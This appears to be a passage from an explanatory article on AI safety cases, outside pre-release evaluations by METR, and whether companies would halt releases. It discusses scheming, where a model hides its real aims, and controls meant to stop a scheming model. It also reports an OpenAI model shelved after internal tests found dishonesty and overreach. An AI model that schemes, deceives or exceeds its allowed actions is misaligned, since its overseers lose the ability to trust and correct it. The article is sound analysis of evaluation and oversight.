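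Outside evaluations can be faster. METR dates its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. A team already working inside the company could begin earlier. However, the terms Anthropic announced in October let METR publish its findings but do not let it halt a release.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies would stop even if they could not make a convincing safety case. In 2025 he estimated that if a company built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at practically everything, there was less than a 20% chance that the company would produce what he called a high-assurance safety case. Such a case might show that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25%.

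One obstacle is security, because the company would have to protect its models from the most determined operations of the most capable states. Another is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Greenblatt thought that even very favourable evidence might leave him with a 3% probability of scheming, 12 times the limit. To meet the limit, the company would need a separate argument, for example that its controls would stop a scheming model.

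He expected that a company that insisted on such a safety case would have to pause for many years and lose its place at the frontier. He did not want even the more responsible companies to do this, because they could use their models to reduce the danger from less responsible ones. He thought a test was worth much less if nobody would act on it when it revealed danger.

Greenblatt has also written that working on safety cases would probably harm researchers' thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. This is close to Leveson's objection. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 framework, reported that thinking about safety cases had instead helped him see problems such as failures too rare to appear in tests. Even so, Clymer now prefers risk reports for the near future, because their purpose is to describe the dangers a company sees rather than to persuade everyone that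 there are none.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

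Five days before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI was shelving its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had found dishonesty and overreach in internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the reasons publicly. The decision is evidence against the view that nothing stops a launch.

It was a fairly easy case, though, because OpenAI already had a strong model on the market, the less-than-a-month-old GPT-6 Astra, and it could keep the base model for later versions. According to thezvi, Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the model. The published accounts credit internal tests, not an outside review or a safety case. Greenblatt and Robinson are more concerned about a model that customers want and that behaves well in tests, but whose developer still can't show that it is safe.

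The longer stoppages of 2026 do not settle the matter either, because they show only that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept a delay of weeks, and Greenblatt's argument concerns a delay of years. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September despite some competitive disadvantage, but an incident prompted the halt. Infocom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said that this had nothing to do with any incident.

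A company could give reviewers more power by promising not to release a model while certain issues remain open, but it would have to specify which ones. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty and "critical" if it would probably change the conclusion. If significant issues had been enough to block a release, Opus 4 would still have been blocked in late October 2025 because three were unresolved, although METR thought its risk was very low.

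METR found no critical issues with Opus 4, or with Opus 4.6 in its May 2026 review, so a rule that blocked releases only over critical issues would have stopped neither model. But METR wrote that without evidence from outside the report, including months of public use, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and marked some issues as critical if the answers were not good enough. Under the same rule, a review before release might therefore have blocked Opus 4.6.
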